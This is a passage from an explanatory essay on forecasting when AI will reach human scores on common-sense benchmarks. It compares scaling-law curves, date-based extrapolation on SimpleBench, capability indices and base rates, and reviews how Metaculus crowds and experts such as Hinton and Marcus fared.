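These are small errors for a jump of this size. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the predictions for PIQA, HellaSwag and Social IQa were still within three points. But this accuracy does not make the formulas useful for predicting when models will match people. They imply that no model of this kind, however large, will ever do so on PIQA or Social IQa. On HellaSwag, the limit is only about a point above the human score, so a slight change in the constants could move the date by many years or mean that models never reach that score.

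Part of the reason is how Bhagia and colleagues scored answers. They had the model rate each option separately and took the one with the lowest loss as its answer. They did this because small models can't yet handle the usual format, in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter. The formulas therefore describe a different test from the one most developers report.

Their results also support using two steps. When they predicted accuracy directly from parameters and text, the average error rose to more than 30 points. They left WinoGrande out of the main study because its losses and scores varied too much, even between neighbouring stages of the same training run.

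Averages over many benchmarks are easier to predict than results on a single one. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, from experiments that used a twentieth of its compute. The 17 tasks included HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. However, the paper started with 46 tasks and kept only those on which a small model already scored at least ten points above chance.

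Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, went up and down, or showed no trend. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a smooth curve in another team's experiments, which used more answer options and a different set-up. A forecaster could therefore find a reliable trend or none on the same benchmark, depending on whose experiments they looked at.

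Predicting how a model larger than any tested so far will perform is much harder than predicting results similar to those already known. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on past BIG-Bench results, and its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in results left out of the training data. But they chose the left-out results at random, so the training data probably included similar results for most of them, such as the same model's result on a similar task.

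### The case against S-curves

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, argued that simple curves are the wrong shape. Progress often follows one trend for a while and then changes to another, and a curve with a single fixed shape can't follow the change. They proposed a formula that joins several trends smoothly. With one change, or "break", it is

*y* = *a* + *b*·*x*^(−*c*₀) · (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*),

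where *y* is a measure such as the error rate and *x* is compute or another measure of scale. Well below *d*, the error above its minimum *a* shrinks at a rate set by *c*₀. Well above *d*, the rate is *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f* sets how gradual the change is.

They fitted this formula and four simpler ones to small-scale results and compared the predictions for larger scales. Theirs was the most accurate on 75% of the language tasks. One of the simpler formulas, which includes Finnveden's kind of S-curve as a special case, was not the most accurate on any of them.

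In 2023 Finnveden responded to a suggestion to use the broken formula for the GPT-N graphs, saying that the scores were too noisy to extrapolate a trend from the last few points. A practical version might be to fit the upper half of the S-curve separately, using only scores above about 50%. This would assume that how fast models first improve on chance doesn't indicate how fast they approach the maximum, which Finnveden found plausible.

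Finnveden's caution about noise seems reasonable. The formula with one break has six constants, and a benchmark may have scores from only eight or ten comparable models. No formula can detect a break beyond the last model tested, either. But if the two halves of the curve are unrelated, early scores on a new benchmark give almost no information about when AI will reach a human score of 90% or more. The objection would then apply to early forecasts that use any curve.

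*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced fixed formulas with a neural network trained to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens, on the grounds that averaging them into one number loses useful information. Across 66 tasks, the network did 44% better than S-curves on average. This method needs detailed data from inside a training run, which outside forecasters rarely have.

### Why training compute predicts less in 2025 and 2026

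Compute predicts accuracy well only while the relationship between the two stays the same. Better algorithms change it by reaching the same loss with less compute. In 2020, Finnveden would not have been surprised by a 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency within five years, or 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. At the upper end, a fourfold yearly increase in compute would have the effect of a tenfold one. The hypothetical benchmark above would then reach 90% on the S-curve in 4.4 years instead of 7.3, so a forecaster who ignored better algorithms would be almost three years off, even with exactly the right curve and growth in compute.

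The link between loss and accuracy also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities even when they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens, but only if they trained on the same data. Leading developers keep changing their data, so the link may differ from one model to the next.

Reasoning at test time is a bigger problem because the formula for loss includes only parameters and training text, not how long a model works on a question. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that PaLM could gain several points on a benchmark by writing out its steps. The effect was much larger by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored about 12 points higher on the original ARC puzzles if it could go far beyond the cost limit than if it stayed within it. A forecast based on o3's training compute would have predicted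 the same score in both cases.

Developers also train reasoning models in an extra stage that rewards correct final answers. This stage uses compute but isn't meant to improve next-word prediction, so a model can become much more accurate without a matching fall in loss. The first step of the two-step method then doesn't capture the improvement.

Forecasters could in principle add these things to the formula if they knew how much compute went into each stage of training and how scores change with the length of reasoning. But leading developers seldom publish even the parameter and training token counts of their newest models. Outsiders know a new model's score and release date, but they usually can't place it on the curve.

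## Extrapolating from dates, with SimpleBench as the example

Release dates are public, so many forecasters plot scores against time. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who tested several forecasting methods on past results, suggest that release dates are informative because they stand in for everything that tends to improve or increase from year to year, such as algorithms and training compute. But a trend over time doesn't show what causes it, so a forecaster who relies on it can't tell when it is about to change.

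SimpleBench is a good test of extrapolating from dates. Every model gets nearly the same prompt and five runs, so scores from different years are easier to compare than on most benchmarks.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The table lists the models that set a new high score on SimpleBench, starting with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The release dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI.

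| Model | Company | Released | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | Google | March 2025 | 51.6% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | Google | 5 June 2025 | 62.4% |
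| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | 86.6% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the first model to beat the human score of 83.7%. Its release date comes from Willison's *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026). Its score comes from a copy of the leaderboard that the browser company Tabbit made on 8 September for *Claude Fable 5.1's Everyday Reasoning and Human Baseline* (2026). The same copy lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. GPT-6 Astra missed the human score by about one answer out of the 1,065 that a model gives in five runs.

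OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Without Fable 5.1, the crossing would still have happened by 8 September, so it didn't depend on one company's schedule.

Models have appeared on SimpleBench's leaderboards soon after their release. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Fable 5's score two days after the model came out. There are two leaderboards, and in Signal to Noise's *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app*, Philip, the benchmark's creator, wrote that new scores would appear on LM Council, another of his sites, before they reached SimpleBench's own. The day a forecasting question resolves might therefore depend slightly on which leaderboard it names.

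### A forecast from two scores

Suppose somebody made a forecast in June 2025 using only o1-preview's 41.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.4%. The models came out 266 days apart. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their scores, *h* is the human score and progress continues at the same pace, the remaining wait is

266 days × (*h* − *s*₂) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁).

For a straight line, this is 266 × 21.3 / 20.7, or 274 days, which puts the crossing on 6 March 2026.

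To extrapolate along an S-curve, the forecaster can first convert all three scores to log-odds and then use the same formula. The log-odds of a score *s*, written as a fraction, are ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and they rise in a straight line whenever *s* follows an S-curve. Random guessing on SimpleBench would score 16.7%. Correcting for this before taking the log-odds turns 41.7% into 30.0%, 62.4% into 54.9% and 83.7% into 80.4%.

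| Method | o1-preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score | Wait | Crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 41.7 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 274 days | 6 March 2026 |
| S-curve, corrected for chance | −0.845 | 0.196 | 1.414 | 311 days | 12 April 2026 |
| S-curve, uncorrected | −0.335 | 0.507 | 1.636 | 357 days | 28 May 2026 |

The correction brings the date forward because it raises the score at which progress is fastest from 50% to 58.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 62.4% is only slightly above 58.3%, so on the corrected curve less of the slowdown has happened by that score and progress is still fast.

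Both S-curves assume that a perfect model would get 100%. If wrong or ambiguous answer keys limited it to 95%, the corrected curve would cross on about 21 May instead of 12 April.

However, infinitely many curves pass through two points, and the forecast depends as much on the choice of points as on the choice of curve. Starting the straight line at Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 instead of o1-preview moves the crossing from March 2026 to mid-October 2025. But between September 2024 and February 2025 the record rose by less than a point a month, and at that pace the remaining 21.3 points would have taken until June 2027.

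A straight line fitted to all six records up to June 2025 reaches 83.7% in late May 2026, nearly three months later than the line through just two of them. The six-record line passes about four percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's score because progress had recently sped up. Six records are too few to show whether the speed-up was a new trend or luck, so the forecaster has to judge which is more likely.

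### From dates to a probability

A forecast of whether AI will pass the human score by the end of 2026 should be a probability, and three dates in spring 2026 don't give one. All three are before the deadline, but they come from the same two scores, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The predicted waits could be too short and still end before the deadline, which was 574 days away in June 2025. The straight line's wait would run past the deadline only if progress ran at less than 48% of its earlier pace, and the uncorrected S-curve's only if it ran at less than 62%. Slowdowns of that size were quite possible, given how much the pace had varied in the previous nine months.

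Suppose, then, that each method has about a two-in-three chance of getting the wait right to within a factor of two, and that it is as likely to be too short as too long. If the logarithm of the true wait follows a normal distribution, the probability of a crossing by the deadline is

Φ(ln(574/*w*) / ln 2),

where *w* is the method's wait in days and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. This comes to 86% for the straight line, 81% for the corrected S-curve and 75% for the uncorrected one. The average is 81%.

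The factor of two is a judgement, and it matters more than the choice of curve. With a factor of 1.5, the average is 93%, and with a factor of three, it is 71%. A forecaster might subtract a little for the chance that the benchmark would close before anybody passed it, and settle on 80%. That forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.04. The same calculation, with the factor of two, gives 28% for a crossing by the end of 2025, which didn't happen, so this forecast would have scored 0.08.

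### How the curves fared

AI surpassed human performance on SimpleBench on 1 September 2026, if we date it by Fable 5.1's release. The straight line put this about six months too early, the corrected S-curve nearly five months and the uncorrected S-curve just over three.

| Model | Record | Straight line | S-curve, corrected | S-curve, uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 73.7% |
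| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 82.6% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | 91.1% | 86.5% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 97.7% | 89.8% | 87.4% |

In November 2025 all three curves were within three points of the record, and the straight line was within about one. By June 2026 the straight line was nine points too high. The uncorrected S-curve did best overall, even though it allows scores below chance. This is probably because its forecasts were the lowest and progress slowed, so the result isn't a reason to leave out the correction on another benchmark.

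The uncorrected S-curve's score for 1 September was also less than a point off, although its crossing date was three months early. Records jump when a company releases a better model and stay flat in between. Fable 5 came out in June, 12 days after the curve's crossing date, and scored 1.8 points below the human score. The next record came 12 weeks later. If Fable 5 had scored two points higher, the curve's crossing date would have been only 12 days early.

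The jumps also make it hard to update a forecast. For more than five months after June 2025, no model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. SimpleBench lists GPT-5, released that August, at 56.7% and GPT-5 Pro at 61.6%. A forecaster might reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled. Then Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by 14 points in one day. A straight line from o1-preview to Gemini 3 Pro crosses the human baseline on 17 February 2026, so the new score made the forecast less accurate.

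### Going through a general score

A single benchmark provides few records to extrapolate from. Two-step methods address this by first predicting a model's general ability, measured on many tests, and then using that to predict the benchmark score.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods. Each started from either training compute or release date. From there it went straight to the benchmark score or passed through one of two general measures:

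- **PC-1** is a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. In earlier work, it accounted for around 80% of that variation.
- **Elo** is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. As in chess, beating a highly rated opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

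The two-step methods fit a straight line from date or compute to the general measure, using only models that were the best so far. They then fit an S-curve from the general measure to the benchmark, using every model.

The back-test covered 38 models and six benchmarks, none of them mainly about common sense. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for the best models as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

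| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Predicting PC-1 from the date, and then the score from PC-1, gave an error of 8.2 points, about a third less than the 12.5 points from using the date alone. The corrected SimpleBench curve rises by about 1.6 points a month near the human score, so these errors correspond to about five and eight months. But few models in each group were the best of their time, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

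Release dates help predict scores only for the best models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all models, strong and weak, release date gave the largest error of any measure, 14.6 points, because companies release small, cheap models all the time.

They then used dates and Elo to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, they predicted 54% in January 2026 with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one. The 33-point gap came entirely from how testers use the model, a source of uncertainty that SimpleBench mostly removes by using a standard prompt.

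### One scale for models and tests

A weighted sum like PC-1 requires every model to take the same tests, and it stops rising once models saturate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that overlap with both.

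Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. To anchor the scale, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its *α* to 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so the formula gives it a WinoGrande score of 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁶), or 83%, compared with its actual score of 87.5%.

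The formula can predict scores below chance. It gives a model with a capability of −2 a score of 12% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real benchmarks can have a floor above 0% and a ceiling below 100%.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend is close to a straight line, even though the formula doesn't use dates.

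Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to the index's *FAQ*. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

### Would the index have helped with SimpleBench?

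The June 2025 forecast can be redone with this index, using Epoch AI's later values of 135.8 for o1-preview and 145.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chance-corrected S-curve through those two models reaches the human score at an index of 157.6. At 14 points a year, Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors would reach that level in ten months, in early April 2026. Extrapolating from the date alone gave almost the same result, 12 April.

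The index rose even faster than this. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 157.6 on 5 March 2026, with a score of 158.6, but the SimpleBench record stayed at 79.6% until June. Applying the same S-curve to other models shows why.

| Model | Index | Predicted SimpleBench score | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 141.5 | 53% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 56% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 71% | 56.7% |
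| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 77% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 79% | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 89% | 81.9% |

The predictions are very good for the later Gemini models, perhaps because an earlier Gemini was one of the two points used to set the curve. They are poor for GPT-5 and very poor for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. A model's score on a general index depends partly on mathematics and coding, which help little with questions about everyday life. SimpleBench's makers explained GPT-4o's 17.8% similarly, suggesting that OpenAI had optimised it for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.

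Ho and colleagues found the same kind of specialisation elsewhere. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They advise checking for such specialisation before using the general trend to forecast a single test.

A two-step forecast should therefore beat a single-test trend when the test is new, only two or three good models have been tested on it, and its scores follow general ability closely. By June 2025 SimpleBench had six records, and its scores didn't follow general ability very closely. The index would have been more useful in September 2024, when o1-preview's score was the only one from a reasoning model.

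Even then, the forecaster would have needed to know how fast the index would rise. At 6 points a year, it would have risen from o1-preview's level to 157.6 in 2028, and at 14 points a year, in April 2026. Averaging many tests reduces the noise in a trend but doesn't show when the trend is about to change.

### How long earlier tests lasted

A forecaster can also ignore scores and make a base-rate forecast from how long AI took to surpass human performance on earlier tests. The main mistake is leaving out tests on which AI has not yet done so, which makes the typical time look shorter than it is.

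A simple way to include the survivors is to divide the number of crossings by the total time that all the tests were open. SWAG lasted about 0.2 years against its single human expert and GLUE about 1.2. HellaSwag and WinoGrande were still unbeaten at the start of 2021, after about 1.6 and 1.5 years. That makes two crossings in 4.5 years, or 0.44 a year. If the rate is constant, the chance of a crossing in the 1.57 years from June 2025 to the end of 2026 is

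1 − e^(−0.44 × 1.57) ≈ 50%.

Adding one old test, the original Winograd sentences, lowers the rate to 0.13 a year and cuts the probability by almost two thirds, to 18%. The test dates from before language models worked well, and no system in the 2022 survey had beaten it after 11 years.

Both figures are well below the 81% from the trends, mainly because they don't account for how close AI already was. By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had covered 68% of the distance from chance to the human score. Restricting the comparison to tests at a similar stage helps only a little. On SWAG, the best score at release had covered 57% of the distance to the expert's score, and BERT closed the rest of the gap in two months. On WinoGrande, the best score at release had covered 66%, and people were still ahead a year and a half later.

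How researchers build a test can also distort its lifetime. Suppose a model fails 300 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the researchers keep only those 300. The model now scores 0%. A second model, no better than the first, also fails 300 of the 1,000, but only 180 of those are on the new test. It scores 40%, so a forecaster would see a 40-point jump without any progress.

Real filtering is less extreme, but scores on tests built this way start low and can rise fast. HellaSwag's first scores covered 32% of the distance from chance to the human score, about half as much as WinoGrande's. By 2021, UNICORN had covered 98% of that distance on HellaSwag and 94% on WinoGrande. *BYOB*, an article on AI benchmarks, describes a similarly low start on a test of general reasoning. Models had become nearly perfect at many tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, so researchers replaced it in 2025 with BIG-Bench Extra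 Hard, on which the best general-purpose model scored 23.9%.

A low first score can also distort the index. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and the data covers only the flat beginning of the S-curve. Forecasts based on those estimates would tend to give dates that are too late.

Some new tests of simple questions leave little time to forecast because leading models nearly solve them by the time they are published. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) presented 544 prompts chosen to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions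 of a question. A base rate built on single-attempt scores would not help predict how long models will take to saturate the stricter measure.

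## How crowds and experts have fared

Forecasters on public sites can weigh trends, base rates and anything else they know. On common-sense benchmarks, they have erred in both directions, overestimating progress on SuperGLUE in 2019 and slightly underestimating it in 2020.

### SuperGLUE, 2019 to 2021

Three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks test common sense: the Winograd task, COPA (on causes and effects) and ReCoRD. In ReCoRD, a system reads a news story and fills in a missing name, often using background knowledge. The other five tasks test reading, word meaning and whether one sentence follows from another. The common-sense tasks make up only 37.5% of the score, so a system could pass the human average mainly by improving on the other five.

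When the first Metaculus question closed on 30 December 2019, the community gave an 85% chance that a system would average 90% on SuperGLUE by 3 May 2020. Half of the forecasts lay between 78% and 92%. The crowd had good reason for optimism, since the best score had risen from 71.5 at the benchmark's release to 88.9, set by Google's T5, by October 2019. Progress then slowed, and no system matched the human score of 89.8 until almost eight months after the deadline.

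The Brier score of 0.7225 covers only the crowd's final forecast of 85%. Metaculus also averages a score over the whole time a question is open. On that scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100. The crowd scored −125.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 79%, so it was probably confident in the wrong answer for most of those five months. It also did slightly worse than its average member, although combining forecasts usually helps.

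Barnett asked when AI would match the human score, and the question was open from 6 August to 1 November 2020. The 37 forecasters had a median of 11 March 2021, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 26 December 2020 to 28 June 2021. The question resolved to 30 December 2020, 71 days before the median and four days after the start of that range. The crowd expected a wait of 130 days from the closing date, but the actual wait was 59. According to the question page, the crowd earned 90.9 points, while a forecast that treated every date as equally likely would have earned 0.

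Both forecasts, the first too early and the second too late, may have gone wrong because forecasters expected the recent pace of progress to continue. In late 2019 the best score had just risen by 17 points in a few months, so one more point by May looked easy. By the autumn of 2020 systems had stayed just below the human score for a year, so a crossing before Christmas looked unlikely.

The form of the questions exaggerates the contrast. The first question had a single deadline, so its crowd would have scored just as badly for a crossing in June 2020 as for one in 2030, while the second crowd got credit for being close. The first result fell somewhere in the latest 15% of its crowd's forecast distribution, and the second fell at about the 26th percentile of its own. A calibrated crowd would often see one late result and one early one, so these two don't show a bias.

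A third crowd was almost exactly right. In a question that closed in February 2021, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best SuperGLUE score on 14 June 2021. The median forecast from 71 forecasters was 90.5, and the actual best score was 90.4. But the question was easy because systems had already passed the human score before it closed, and forecasters only had to predict that the best score would change little over the next four months.

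Metaculus' *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* (2020) excluded fine-tuned systems. The median forecast among 47 forecasters was 30 June 2023, more than two years after the median for fine-tuned systems, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2022 to March 2025. Metaculus still hadn't resolved the question in August 2025. This is only weak evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic, because developers seldom reported SuperGLUE scores by then and a capable model may never have been tested on it.

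### A test of reading long stories

A crowd was clearly too optimistic about QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about texts of several thousand words, many of them short stories. elifland (2022), in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, invited forecasts for 1 January 2025. SAT-style scoring deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so if a system answers every question and gets a share *a* right, its score is

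*a* − (1 − *a*)/3 = (4*a* − 1)/3.

The scores are corrected for guessing in the usual way. The 36 forecasters expected a score of 80.6, or about 85% correct answers, but the best score was 69.7, or about 77% correct.

Forecasters could revise their predictions until the deadline, so the difficulty of seeing three years ahead only partly explains the error. Some had probably stopped updating, and others may have expected somebody to submit a stronger model. Even if a crowd correctly judges what models can do, its forecast of the benchmark score can be wrong because nobody has tested those models on it.

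### The AI progress tournament

A large set of questions gives better evidence of bias than individual ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament (2020), which offered $50,000 in prizes. Its 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, the number of research papers and economic indicators. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

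Prieto measured each result by its percentile in the crowd's forecast. For example, if the crowd gives a 90% chance that the best score will be below 60, and it turns out to be exactly 60, the result is at the 90th percentile, which means progress was faster than the crowd expected. If a crowd has no bias, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 and average about 50. Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which lower numbers mean faster progress.

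Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were consistent with no bias. By topic, the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and research papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain an error that small.

The results of the 32 benchmark questions fell, on average, at the 63rd percentile of the crowd's forecasts. This is weaker evidence of bias than 32 separate results would be, because the questions covered only 13 tests and indices. Metaculus asked about most of these for two or three dates, so one good new system could push several results above the forecasts. Averaging the results for each test first, and then across tests, gives 62. If the crowd were unbiased and the 13 tests were independent, an average at least that far from 50 would occur by chance about one time in seven.

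The underestimation was also mostly on image tests:

| Type of benchmark | Questions | Average percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 19 | 73 |
| Language | 11 | 57 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2 | 0 |

For language, the 57th percentile is close enough to the 50th that the difference could be luck. The language questions covered next-word prediction, reading comprehension, turning questions into database queries, and SuperGLUE. Only SuperGLUE had a substantial common-sense part, and its result was at the 51st percentile. The tournament therefore gives almost no evidence that crowds underestimate progress on common-sense benchmarks.

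Some errors on image tests resemble the second SuperGLUE error. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, forecasters expected the record to stay almost unchanged through June 2021. A better system appeared about a month after the question closed. On an index of image-classification scores, their early forecast was close to the eventual result, but they lowered it as months passed without a new record. But Prieto found no clear common cause for the biggest misses across all four categories.

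### How accurate the tournament was

Prieto used a logarithmic score to compare the crowd's forecasts with an even spread of probability over the whole range of possible answers. A score of 0 means the crowd did no better than the even spread, and each extra point doubles the probability it put near the correct answer. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, or 1.6 times as much probability as the even spread, while all numerical and date questions on Metaculus averaged 2.17, or 4.5 times as much. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread.

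In a reply to Prieto, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that many of these questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for the site. He also explained why 70% isn't as low as it sounds, using the total of two fair dice as an example. A forecaster who knows the exact odds gives only the totals from 5 to 9 a higher probability than an even spread across all 11 possible totals would. Even this perfect forecaster beats the even spread on only 67% of rolls, because that is how often one of those five totals comes up.

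A July 2021 analysis, one of three others that Prieto cites, covered 64 resolved AI questions and found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than they got. This leans the opposite way from Prieto's finding but doesn't necessarily conflict with it. Underestimates on benchmarks can cancel out overestimates on hardware and papers, so the overall bias depends partly on how many questions of each type are in the set.

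An analysis from March 2023 found that forecasters had a worse Brier score on some of Metaculus' AI questions than on its questions in general. Metaculus then reviewed all 152 AI questions that had resolved, 64 of them yes/no and 88 about numbers or dates. Its forecasters did significantly better than chance on both types but worse than the site's average.

Prieto also scored forecasts that leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts made on an earlier set of 34 questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. Their average score on the 11 numerical questions was 1.766, well above the tournament's 0.701, and their forecasts showed no bias. Their knowledge may have helped, but the questions differed from the tournament's, and 11 is a small sample.

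In 2023 Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but did not assume this would continue, because forecasters could learn from the result and Prieto had already become more optimistic. Adjusting a crowd forecast for an old bias risks repeating a correction that the crowd has already made.

### Hinton's ten years

Experts have made bolder predictions about common sense than crowds have. In May 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then working at Google, predicted that computers would have common sense within a decade. The Guardian reported the prediction in *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), and Android Authority (2015) connected it with Google's work on "thought vectors", which represent thoughts as lists of numbers.

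Whether Hinton's forecast was right depends on the test. By late 2019, AI scored about 90% on the Winograd sentences, the leading test of common sense when he made the forecast. But when the decade ended in May 2025, AI was still more than a year from passing the human score on SimpleBench.

The writer Calum Chace repeated Hinton's prediction in a 2016 book, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed. According to Chace, Hanson saw no chance that machines would have common sense by 23 July 2026 and offered odds of 50 to 1. At those odds, Hanson would lose money on average if the probability were above about 2%.

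In *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2016) sided with Chace. Lemire conceded that nobody knew how to give machines common sense, or even how to define it, but argued that companies had a strong incentive to try because machines would need it to drive cars or clean houses. Lemire added that deep learning had shown that programs could work without anybody understanding how, and that ten years was a long time in computing.

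The wager's main weakness was its wording. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that "full human level common sense AI" could be a much higher standard than the one Hinton and Chace had in mind. If Chace and Hanson had agreed to use SimpleBench's human score, which didn't exist yet, as the standard, Hanson would have won by 40 days. It is unclear whether they have settled the bet. If passing such a test counts as common sense, a probability below 2% was almost certainly too low, even though AI reached that score just after the deadline.

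### Marcus on films and novels

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made more specific predictions. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said to expect artificial general intelligence by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and accurately explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
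- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including about things the text only implies
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus adapted the list from work with Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the early Winograd schemas. The first two items need common sense because novels and films leave much of what happens unstated. Marcus argued that AI did well in common situations, for which it had plenty of data, but still failed in rare ones. People can reason through unfamiliar situations, and Marcus thought developers would need new methods, not just more data, to build systems that can do the same.

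Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two of the five tasks, and others soon raised the stake to $500,000. A week later Musk had not replied. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do at least three of them.

Forecasters almost unanimously disagree with Marcus about the novel. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* stood at 99% with 402 forecasters. The related question about films was also at 99%, and the one about AI achieving at least three of the five was at 96%. By November 2025, the Metaculus figure for the novel had risen to 99.8%. Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, which its creator judges instead of Marcus, was at 96% in April 2025.

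The Metaculus question runs until 2030, so the prediction about novels could still technically prove correct. The crowd's 99.8% forecast gives this very little chance, considering that "reliably" has no agreed meaning. If judges required a model to answer 1,000 questions about a new novel without a mistake, one with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each question right would pass only 37% of the time.

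### The wager with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage write in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

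At these odds, Brundage needs a probability of 20/22, or about 91%, to break even. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only 17% in January 2025, with 54 forecasters. If the crowd was right, Brundage's expected loss was

0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000 = $16,260.

(The loss is partly notional, since both have promised to donate their amounts to charity whoever wins.)

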